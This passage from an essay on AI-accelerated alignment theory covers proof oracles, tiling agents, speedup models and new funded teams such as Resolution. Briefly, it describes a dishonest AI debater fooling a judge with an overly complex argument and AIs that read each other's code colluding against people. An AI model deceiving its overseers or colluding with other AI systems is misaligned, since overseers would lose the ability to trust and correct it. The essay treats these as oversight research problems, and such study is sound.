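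5. If alignment is easy, ordinary methods may be enough. If it is hard, guarantees are worth more, so making them cheap helps most in the worlds that are otherwise most dangerous.

By December the first step looked about right, and perhaps a little cautious. In October OpenAI had released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to reporting that Torres summarises. That is much like using an oracle, but the Riemann hypothesis took Alpöge months of repeated work with Claude, so an expert still had to guide the search for the hardest problems.

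The second step has held up less well, because AI research has accelerated too. METR's best estimate in November was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Kumar's dates, the favourable period would last about 21 months, from March 2027 to December 2028. If AI research now goes twice as fast as those forecasts assumed, the superhuman researcher would arrive around December 2027 and the period would last about nine months. That is probably too pessimistic, because forecasters usually allow for some acceleration, but it would leave very little time to invent a way of writing specifications.

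### Objections and replies

Kaarel Hänni, an alignment researcher, thought most of the difficulty lay in the fourth step. He wrote that turning a scientific, technological or philosophical problem into a well-defined mathematical one is usually most of the work, and that nobody knows how to do it systematically. He thought there were very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite economists or physicists, and currently basically none whose solution would help much with AGI, though he allowed that finding one pivotal and tractable problem would be enough.

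The Navier–Stokes equations illustrate his point. Aircraft designers got useful answers from the equations long before anyone knew whether solutions to them could break down, and the new theorem is unlikely to change how wings are designed.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* illustrates the same difficulty in alignment. It includes the diamond alignment problem, which is to design an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, because diamond should be easier to specify than human values. But a specification in terms of carbon atoms depends on the AI continuing to believe in carbon atoms, the problem de Blanc studied with his five-place corridor. A reader objected that many items on the list weren't true-or-false statements in formal logic.

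Kumar replied that easily produced proofs help even when nobody has a complete specification. He drew on how mathematicians decide whether to believe the unproved assumptions behind cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how hard computations are. They combine intuition with many related theorems, and he thought they would understand their field sooner if each theorem took almost no effort to prove. Physicists could likewise test sets of axioms with much less effort, game theorists could work out equilibria in more general settings, and some moral philosophers could quickly see what their theories imply. He admitted that such results are harder to interpret outside mathematics.

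Five months later, his example proved more apt than he could have known. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of these unproved assumptions, and researchers had built many results on it. As he had said it would, easily produced mathematical evidence corrected a belief that a whole community had used for years. But it could do so only because the belief was already stated precisely.

In the same discussion, Kumar arranged problems by how hard they are to specify. Software is near the easy end, since people can often state exactly what a program must never do. The properties of minds, which he thought were plausibly central to solving alignment in full, are at the hard end. He wanted to build tools for the problems in between, such as breaking a neural network into understandable circuits. ARC's goal of estimating a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling also seems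 to belong in the middle. It is one of the better answers to Hänni because it is nearly precise enough to give to an oracle and achieving it would be useful.

Another commenter thought AI might well become superhuman at proofs without becoming good at inventing concepts. It would be hard to tell such an AI from a genuine oracle from the outside, unless people later solved problems that it had tried and failed to solve. The commenter also thought alignment needed better conceptual insight more than guarantees. Kumar agreed about what alignment needed, but thought this kind of AI was less likely than the commenter did. He added that even this kind of AI would help people build theories, because they could test a definition's consequences much more easily.

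Others asked why theory would help safety more than capabilities. A full understanding of singular learning theory, for example, might lead to training methods that reach good solutions faster. One answer was that theory has barely affected deep learning over the past twenty years, because developers can rely on trial and error. This explains why developers have needed theory less, but they would still use it if it became easy to get. When someone asked in 2023 whether language models could speed up mathematical safety work, David Manheim expected them to help capabilities at least as much, and thought models good enough to do so would do more harm than good.

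### One question in four steps

The tiling agents problem, of when an agent should trust its successor, shows which parts of the work an oracle could take over.

Someone first has to choose what it means for an agent to trust its successor, and no calculation can settle which definition people should want. Under one definition, the agent can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Under another, the agent adopts the successor's probabilities, so if it learns that the successor gives a statement a 90% chance, it does too. Under a third, the agent expects things to go at least as well, by its own goals, with the successor in charge. A successor could be right about every fact, and so deserve trust in either of the first two senses, but still want something terrible. The third definition avoids this problem but relies on the agent's forecast of what a smarter successor will do.

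The definition then leads to conjectures. The obvious one for the proof-based definition is that an agent can trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

An oracle can take over at this point. Löb's theorem rules the conjecture out unless the agent's axioms are contradictory, and an oracle could have proved this for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in minutes. It could then have moved on to the probabilistic definition, where the result is more encouraging. *Logical Induction* proves that, in the long run, a logical inductor that expects its future self to be confident of a statement is already confident of it.

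Finally, somebody has to check that the theorem matters. It concerns a reasoner and a later version of the same reasoner, and it guarantees trust only about facts and only in the long run. A developer wants to know whether a particular network, which may have been trained quite differently from the last one, will pursue the right goals from its first day. Someone would still have to argue that the theorem is relevant to that case.

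The 3-SAT result shows how far apart a correct theorem and a useful one can be. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Szeider also confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. The definition and proof were right, but the algorithm is no faster on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The result is important to complexity theorists, who wanted to know whether ETH was true, but it offers almost nothing to someone who wants to solve 3-SAT problems.

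An oracle might not even make the proofs easy. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion of how academics are reacting to AI, a commenter noted that work on tiling agents involves proofs about arbitrary programs. Programs are so varied that most such questions are intractable, and mathematicians usually make progress by finding special cases with more structure.

The commenter thought other problems, such as counterlogicals, were too vague to start on. Counterlogicals are meant to describe what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and the agent choosing between $5 and $10 needs something like them. But they don't exist in ordinary mathematics, so someone first has to use philosophical argument to decide what properties they should have. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems had the same impression.

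### How much faster would theory go?

Let p be the share of research time that goes on proofs. If proofs become instant and nothing else changes, a year's work takes 1 − p of a year, so research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

This is Amdahl's law with unlimited workers on the proofs. The speedup is a factor of 1.4 if p is 30% and 5 if p is 80%. The table applies this factor to the model of the race, where solutions arrive at 5% a year before the speedup. A 15-year minimum wait also gets shorter, on the assumption that proofs take up the same share of any minimum wait.

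| Share of time spent on proofs | Speed-up | P, AI at 20% a year | P, AI at 40% a year | P with a 15-year minimum, AI at 20% | P with a 15-year minimum, AI at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 26% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% | 5 | 56% | 38% | 30% | 12% |

If AI also doubles the rate at which transformative AI arrives, proofs must take up at least half of theorists' time for P not to fall. At 30%, theorists work faster but P still falls. A large p has the greatest effect for people who believe in a long minimum, because it shortens that minimum. At 80%, the 15-year minimum drops to three years, and P rises from 1% to 30%.

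Logical induction provides a rough estimate of p, the share of research time spent on proofs. The paper came 38 months after MIRI's 2013 workshop, but only about six months after MIRI described the open problem that led to the solution. If all of those six months and none of the earlier time went to proofs, p was 16%, and instant proofs would have made the whole project only 1.2 times as fast. Researchers had certainly been proving things about less successful ideas in the earlier years, which would raise p. But Garrabrant also spent part of the last six months finding the right definition, which would lower it.

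What counts as proof also matters. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* divides the work of formalising a theory in Lean into five tasks:

- deciding which concepts and theorems the theory needs
- translating them into Lean
- breaking big theorems into small ones
- proving the small ones
- finding out why Lean rejected something

If all five tasks took equally long, an AI that only proved small theorems would speed up the work by a factor of 1.25, and one that did everything except the first task would speed it up by a factor of five. Today's models are much closer to the second kind, since 17 million lines of Lean are too many to write by hand. But the list leaves out the time a theorist spends developing a theory to formalise, which in alignment may be most of the total.

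Kumar's point about testing definitions can raise p considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theorist has to try 20 definitions to find a good one, and each takes two weeks to think up and ten weeks to explore by proving things about it. Instant proofs would cut the search from 240 weeks to 40, making it six times as fast. If each definition also needs four weeks of thought about whether its theorems apply to real AI systems, the search falls from 320 weeks to 120, which is only 2.7 times as fast. Those four weeks per definition make up two-thirds of the remaining time. A theorist who learns more from each attempt might also need fewer attempts.

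AI that only made proofs easier would clearly favour alignment theory. If AI developers spend 2% of their time on proofs, making proofs instant speeds up capabilities research by only about 2%. But the companies that train models to prove theorems also train them to write code and run experiments, and METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic reflects all of that help.

### Has AI produced new concepts?

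If AI could also choose the definitions, p would matter much less. Ruthenis, who expects his own agenda to need new mathematics, argued after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result that AI mathematics so far was "conceptually stale". He saw it as counterexamples and other constructions that were very laborious to assemble but used known methods and parts. He found it telling that AI had produced such a big result before even a small conceptual insight. He allowed that enough training might remove the difference, since a large enough search can in principle find anything, but he thought the evidence pointed the other way.

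A commenter agreed and suggested judging a result by whether other experts have to learn new ways of thinking to follow it. When the best mathematicians do great work, this takes other experts weeks or months. AI's results hadn't required it, because people with the right background could usually see at once what the AI had done.

The Riemann proof fits this description less well. It isn't a counterexample, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes both Alpöge and Claude contributing substantial ideas. Alpöge moved the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is evidence that AI can contribute an important idea to a proof, but it is weaker evidence about formalisation, since Alpöge chose the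 setting and the goal had been fixed since 1859.

It may take years to find out whether the proof contains new concepts. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which could be true whether it contains a new idea or is an enormous combination of old ones. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day.

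Some AI proofs are easier to learn from than others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". By contrast, according to a label on its page, people understand "some parts" of Anthropic's 3-SAT paper. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he was in awe of an AI solution in his own area of quantum computing, but that the Lean proof gave him no understanding and that understanding it would take time.

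How much this matters depends on what someone wants from alignment theory. If a company had the right definition of a dangerous action and a proof that its AI would never take one, it could rely on the proof even if it were 17 million unreadable lines long. Kumar's guarantees are of this kind. Wentworth wants to understand concepts well enough to know what to look for inside a network, and a proof that nobody understands would do little for that. It would also do little to help a theorist choose the next definition, which is where Kumar hoped easily produced proofs would save the most time.

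AI has also become useful for checking arguments that aren't written in Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Alignment theorists write many informal arguments, so a tool that finds problems within hours could save them a lot of time, even when there is nothing yet to formalise, though it may miss what a definition leaves out.

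### Problems from alignment theory

None of the headline results of 2026 settled an open problem in alignment theory, though smaller results that few people have noticed may have. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settled open questions about programs that read each other's code, but its computer-checked proofs aren't evidence that AI found them, since a computer can also check proofs that people found. The lack of a prominent example doesn't show that AI is bad at this kind of mathematics. Companies get far more attention for solving a problem that every mathematician has heard of, and alignment theory has few precise problems for them to work on.

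That may be changing. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems during the writing of the survey *Math for AI safety*. The problems are now public, organised into eight research agendas for mathematicians to work on. This is an attempt to use AI for the step Hänni considers the bottleneck, so that nobody has to wait for a theorist to write each question.

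Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. He wrote that those parts require people to live with unresolved questions for years, treat their basic ideas as provisional and sometimes replace them. He thinks that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution. In his view, a long list of precise questions would probably consist of the easier ones.

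The collection should at least provide a cheap test of whether a shortage of proofs was holding theory back. At a few thousand dollars a problem, somebody could soon give an AI every question in it that is precise enough to have an answer. If some of the answers change how people try to align real systems, Kumar was right about the shortage. Correct solutions that change nobody's plans would strongly support Hänni.

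## 2026: large teams and new money for alignment theory

MIRI's record couldn't show whether a much larger group would make faster progress, but in 2026 other organisations began to spend large sums on alignment theory. One is building a single large team, a British programme has funded 60 separate projects, and several people are trying to recruit mathematicians who have never worked on alignment.

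The large team is Resolution, which launched in June under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues left the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found it with researchers from Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has since awarded Resolution $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the team needs. Coefficient Giving made the decision within six weeks of the first conversation. At its 2020 rate of spending, MIRI would have taken more than 21 years to spend $160 million.

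Resolution comes closer than any earlier effort to the kind of $100 million project that Kumar said in May was missing, although its grant has to pay for salaries as well as computing.

### Why one large organisation?

AI companies mostly rely on testing to find out whether a model is safe. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to find reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One such reason would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and data. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to match those assumptions more closely. They don't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

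They know of no approach that is very likely to work by itself, so they plan to pursue several. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first areas would be learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", the bundles of related traits that models pick up from human text. The main argument for combining them in one organisation is that partial success in one area may fill a gap in another.

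Debate, a form of scalable oversight, has a gap of this kind. Two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with people debating the answers to physics problems. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could challenge them to find it. Irving says nobody has a good solution yet.

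How badly this flaw would affect AI debaters depends partly on which shortcuts they learn in training, which is a question for learning theory. Learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could provide that target.

A simple model shows why this favours a wide range of research. Suppose each area has a 20% chance of a partial success, and any two partial successes have a 10% chance of fitting together into a solution (both numbers are invented). With five areas, the chance of at least one fit is about 4%. With ten areas, it is about 15%, because the number of possible pairs rises from 10 to 45. If a solution had to come from a single area, doubling the number of areas could at most double the chance.

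Researchers in separate organisations can also read each other's papers, so the case for a single organisation depends on speed. The founders point out that if groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get very few exchanges. For example, a result might need eight steps, each taking three months of thought and followed by a handover to another area. The result would take six years if each handover took six months, but a little over two years if each took a week.

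This saves serial time, but only by cutting the wait between steps. If each step needed three years of thought, faster handovers would reduce the total only from 28 years to about 24. People who think alignment needs deep new concepts therefore have less reason to expect much from a shared office.

A large organisation can also spread some large costs across its teams. AI companies keep some of their best models private for a while and may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack good security. One organisation can pay for that security once for all its teams. The teams can also share the software that lets AI run experiments and check results. If automation works well, Resolution's founders expect it to produce most of the organisation's impact.

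They think theory makes automation safer, because a wrong idea then has to get past both a proof and an experiment. Even so, they describe automated alignment research as "possible, if not necessarily in time". They accept Bowkis and colleagues' warning that some AI mistakes will be very hard to catch, and they don't think today's models have the research taste of the best researchers.

Irving's optimism depends on the mathematics being shallow. If alignment needs decades of deep theory, he thinks the situation is very rough. But if it mostly needs a good definition that nobody has looked for properly, he thinks strong theorists with AI help might make real progress in six months or a year. He thinks this is possible because the field is at most 25 years old and has tried only a few approaches. In the race model with AI arriving at 20% a year, a one-year minimum lowers P from 20% to 16%,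 while a 15-year minimum lowers it to 1%. The depth of the mathematics therefore matters more to Resolution's chances than whether it has 40 staff or 80.

Yudkowsky doubts that any organisation of this kind can succeed. In a debate with Irving at a conference in August, he said that aligning superintelligence was roughly beyond the reach of today's human institutions and anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

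A large new employer can also weaken the rest of the field. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may hire people who would otherwise have started their own groups. They don't plan to hire many people who need a lot of mentoring, though they worry about how this will affect younger researchers with new ideas. Part of the grant is meant to fund work elsewhere, which may help a little.

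### The agent foundations team

Resolution's agent foundations team consists of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. It plans to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, and it includes both authors of *Embedded Agency*. Gillen lists three current projects:

- a theory of concepts, building on earlier work called condensation, which studies how minds organise information
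- a theory of trust and legitimacy, which is closely related to the question of when an agent should trust its successor
- better foundations for game theory

The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research. Gillen isn't sure how much this will help. Hänni has doubts because he thinks most of the difficulty lies in formalisation.

Gillen also worried that research on automating alignment might help people build more capable AI. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing AI, but he wrote that by joining, the team was not endorsing everything else the organisation does.

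His doubts about what his team can achieve if ASI comes soon also apply to most other AI safety work. This is one reason he generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race above technical research. Irving also wants more time, and answered "now" when the interviewer asked when AI companies should slow down.

Although Resolution is large, this team is about as small as MIRI's was. Its five people would need eight years to match MIRI's 40 or so researcher-years. If superintelligence arrives in the two to three years that Irving considers most likely, they will complete only 10 to 15 researcher-years. If AI made them five times as fast, they could match MIRI's total in under two years. The team's prospects therefore depend much more on AI speeding up its work, or on superintelligence arriving later, than on how many people Resolution hires for its other teams.

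### Small grants and visiting mathematicians

While Irving's group was still in government, it ran the Alignment Project, a programme with nearly the opposite design. The project launched in July 2025 and offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers in many fields. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 from a total of £27 million. If the whole fund went to those projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

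Only some of the projects concern foundational problems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems, including rules for what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.

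OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that breakthroughs on the way to AGI may change the alignment problem, so the field needs "uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's main methods failed. This is the best argument for many small grants, since extra lines of research add little if they all share a mistaken assumption.

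In February the UK AI Security Institute expected to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer. Applications are now closed, and the institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Some of the people who ran the project have moved to Resolution, which may be part of the reason. Irving describes the change as a shift from building a field of human researchers toward investing in automation.

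Jacob Tsimerman is trying to bring more mathematicians into AI safety. In July he won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. He took leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI, and in September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, where he is scientific director. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to work with the people developing the most advanced models, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. Coefficient Giving has provided an initial $10 million.

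If a semester lasts four months, 30 visiting professors would contribute ten researcher-years, a quarter of what MIRI's agent foundations work received in a decade. But the professors would be beginners and would spend much of that time learning the subject. That may still be worthwhile if some of them continue the work afterwards.

The institute also plans to skip academic peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. This seems reasonable for proofs, which computers can increasingly check. It is riskier for the claim that a theorem applies to real AI, because other people need time to find faults in that claim.

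*We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) makes the general case that people need mathematics to understand the foundations of a technology rigorously. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) makes a more specific argument. Its founders include cryptographers, whose field has a good record of replacing vague ideas with exact ones. People used to call a cipher secure if nobody had broken it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined a secure encryption method as one whose encrypted messages give an eavesdropper with limited computing power essentially no help in working out anything about the originals. Cryptographers could then prove that a method met this standard, given assumptions about which computations are hard.

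RESI wants definitions like this for AI safety, along with proofs of what is impossible. Cryptographers have repeatedly produced such definitions, which weakens Hänni's claim that nobody knows how to formalise things systematically. However, they usually know roughly what an attacker wants and what counts as a break. It is much less clear what would count as an AI having the wrong goals.

### A problem that newcomers can start on

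The mathematician Lionel Levine is trying to make it easier for others to start working on AI safety. He organised his survey, *Math for AI safety*, by branch of mathematics so that readers could turn straight to their own. Its open problems need no background in AI safety, and readers can submit solutions and new problems to the accompanying public collection.

The first problem is about FairBot, a program of the kind that LaVictoire and others studied in 2013, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Two FairBots cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other, because by Löb's theorem a proof exists that they both cooperate, and each of them finds it. This version of FairBot can search for proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop at some point, say after checking every proof of up to k symbols. Andrew Critch showed that two copies of such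 a program still cooperate if k is large enough, and Levine asks how large k must be.

The answer matters because thresholds of a few thousand symbols and of 2^1000 symbols would both satisfy Critch's theorem, but no computer could ever reach the second. Levine suggests starting with a small experiment in which someone picks two simple programs and a weak logical system, runs the search, and records the smallest k at which cooperation appears.

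This problem is precise and has a natural first step, so it is a good one for a mathematician or an AI to work on. How much the answer would help with alignment is less clear, because today's AI agents are neural networks, which don't decide whether to cooperate by searching through formal proofs. Levine also warns that AIs able to read each other's code might use the same mechanism to collude against people.

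Levine knows that good definitions matter at least as much as good proofs. In one of his examples, a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit", and instead measures how long they stay on the site. Content that makes them angry or addicted then scores well. He thinks mathematicians can help most at this early stage, when someone decides what the system should do and how to measure it.

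### Can newcomers reach the parts that matter?

Some people in the field don't want mathematicians to join it in large numbers. The discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* began with a mathematician's report that leading colleagues were leaving for OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes. The author mainly wanted to persuade them not to go, and saw recruiting any of them to alignment as a stretch goal. Personal conversations had already persuaded about 20 people to put the chance of disaster above 5%. In the model of the race, persuading people not to speed up AI lowers a, the rate at which it arrives, even if none of them is good at alignment.

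Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks it isn't feasible to point newcomers at the parts of the problem that matter, gave a further reason in this discussion. In the early 2010s, people at MIRI used to say that alignment looked like a programming problem but was really more of a mathematical one. He would now add that this apparently mathematical problem is really more of a philosophical one, about the basic nature of minds. On this view, someone could solve every problem on Levine's list without addressing the main one. He acknowledged that he might be deluded, and suggested that mathematicians work on human intelligence amplification instead.

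Benson-Tilsen's claim that three times all past alignment research would fall far short is hard to test by counting people. In 18 months, 80 people could put in 120 researcher-years, three times MIRI's 40. But his claim was about the whole field, and he thinks most people don't do the kind of thinking the problem needs. If he is right, a large organisation could work many more hours than MIRI did and still make little progress on the foundational problems.

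Irving is more hopeful about outsiders. He thinks that creativity in finding definitions is one mark of a world-class theorist, and that this skill has a good enough chance of carrying over to alignment. The history of cryptography and Claude Shannon's definition of information give him some support, but neither shows that this can happen within three years.

One commenter thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard, but wrote that progress is possible and that someone has to make the problems tractable without losing their relevance to AI. Levine's first problem is clearly tractable, but it may not be relevant to AI.

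Wei Dai worried about newcomers' judgement. He thinks the people with the best strategic sense saw the danger early and joined the field before AI was popular, so each new wave lowers the average strategic sense. Newcomers might then do harm while believing they are helping. Dai has also distinguished legible safety problems, which company leaders can easily see, from illegible ones. Leaders may hold back an AI until the legible problems are solved, so solving those could bring the release forward while the illegible ones remain unsolved. Work on precise mathematical problems could easily have this effect, because a company can point to a theorem as progress.

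Another participant replied that the average may not matter, because organisations often work by having many technically skilled people defer to a few with good judgement. Dai answered that this would be more convincing if the field had such a group, but that even the early researchers fall well short. Nobody wrote down the distinction between legible and illegible problems until late 2025, though it seems obvious in hindsight.

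Others listed places for mathematicians to go, including ARC, Vanessa Kosoy's programme and Resolution. But one mathematician leaving academic physics for AI safety reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had received too many. If so, the immediate shortage is of people who can select and guide newcomers, which fits Dai's concern, and another thousand interested mathematicians would add little for now.

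Someone also asked whether turning alignment problems into attractive puzzles had ever produced useful results or interested people in the larger problem. Nobody gave an example. The mathematician Xiaoyu He believes that many unsolved safety problems are substantively mathematical, but *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him describing "enticing little puzzles" as his colleagues' way of avoiding heavy subjects. A collection of open problems could draw such people in or give them another way to avoid thinking about the danger.

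### Will a larger team stack?

Resolution's structure reflects part of Soares's argument that leading alignment researchers don't make faster progress by joining forces on one idea. Each research director will control the direction, culture and hiring of their own area, so the ten leaders won't have to pursue a single idea. The organisation is testing the weaker claim that people with different ideas can speed each other up by working together and sharing tools.

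Chance alone should produce some good partnerships in a large group. If one pair in 200 to 1,000 is a good match, as a commenter on Soares's essay guessed, the 3,160 pairs among 80 researchers should include about 3 to 16 matches. The five people on the agent foundations team form only ten pairs, so they would have at most a 5% chance of including a match if they had been picked at random. They were not, and Demski and Garrabrant had already written well-known work together. A small team may gain more from choosing people who are known to work well together than from growing.

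The clearest evidence for stacking would be a result that combines ideas from two areas and that neither team was close to reaching alone. A research director replacing their own definitions with a colleague's would also be evidence. If, after two years, each team still uses its own definitions and produces about as much per person as its leaders did before they joined, Soares will look right.

Irving wants Resolution to celebrate proofs that a method can't work, as complexity theorists do. Complexity theory has three famous barriers, each showing that a whole family of techniques can't settle whether P equals NP, and they help researchers avoid dead ends. If learning theorists and complexity theorists together found a similar barrier for debate, it would be evidence that researchers' contributions can build on one another, even though it would make alignment look harder. It would also strengthen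 the case for slowing down, and the founders chose to stay independent of the AI companies partly because, they said, "We might need to yell".

By early December 2026 there was little to judge. Resolution's launch post, its grant announcement and Gillen's account of his team described plans but contained no new theorems or experiments. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute was three months old, and the 60 British projects had received their awards less than ten months earlier. Levine had published his survey and his collection, which consists mostly of questions. Logical induction took about three years from MIRI's first workshop on the subject, so the lack of a comparable result after six months is almost no evidence about whether larger teams help.

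Even a large number of results in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because AI is also improving and could make five people as productive as fifty used to be. The fairest comparison would be with small groups that have the same models and a similar computing budget per researcher. John Wentworth and David Lorell, for example, work as a pair on questions close to those of Gillen's team. If Resolution's teams learn more per person than such groups, Resolution's size is probably helping. If they don't, the money might have done more good spread across twenty pairs.
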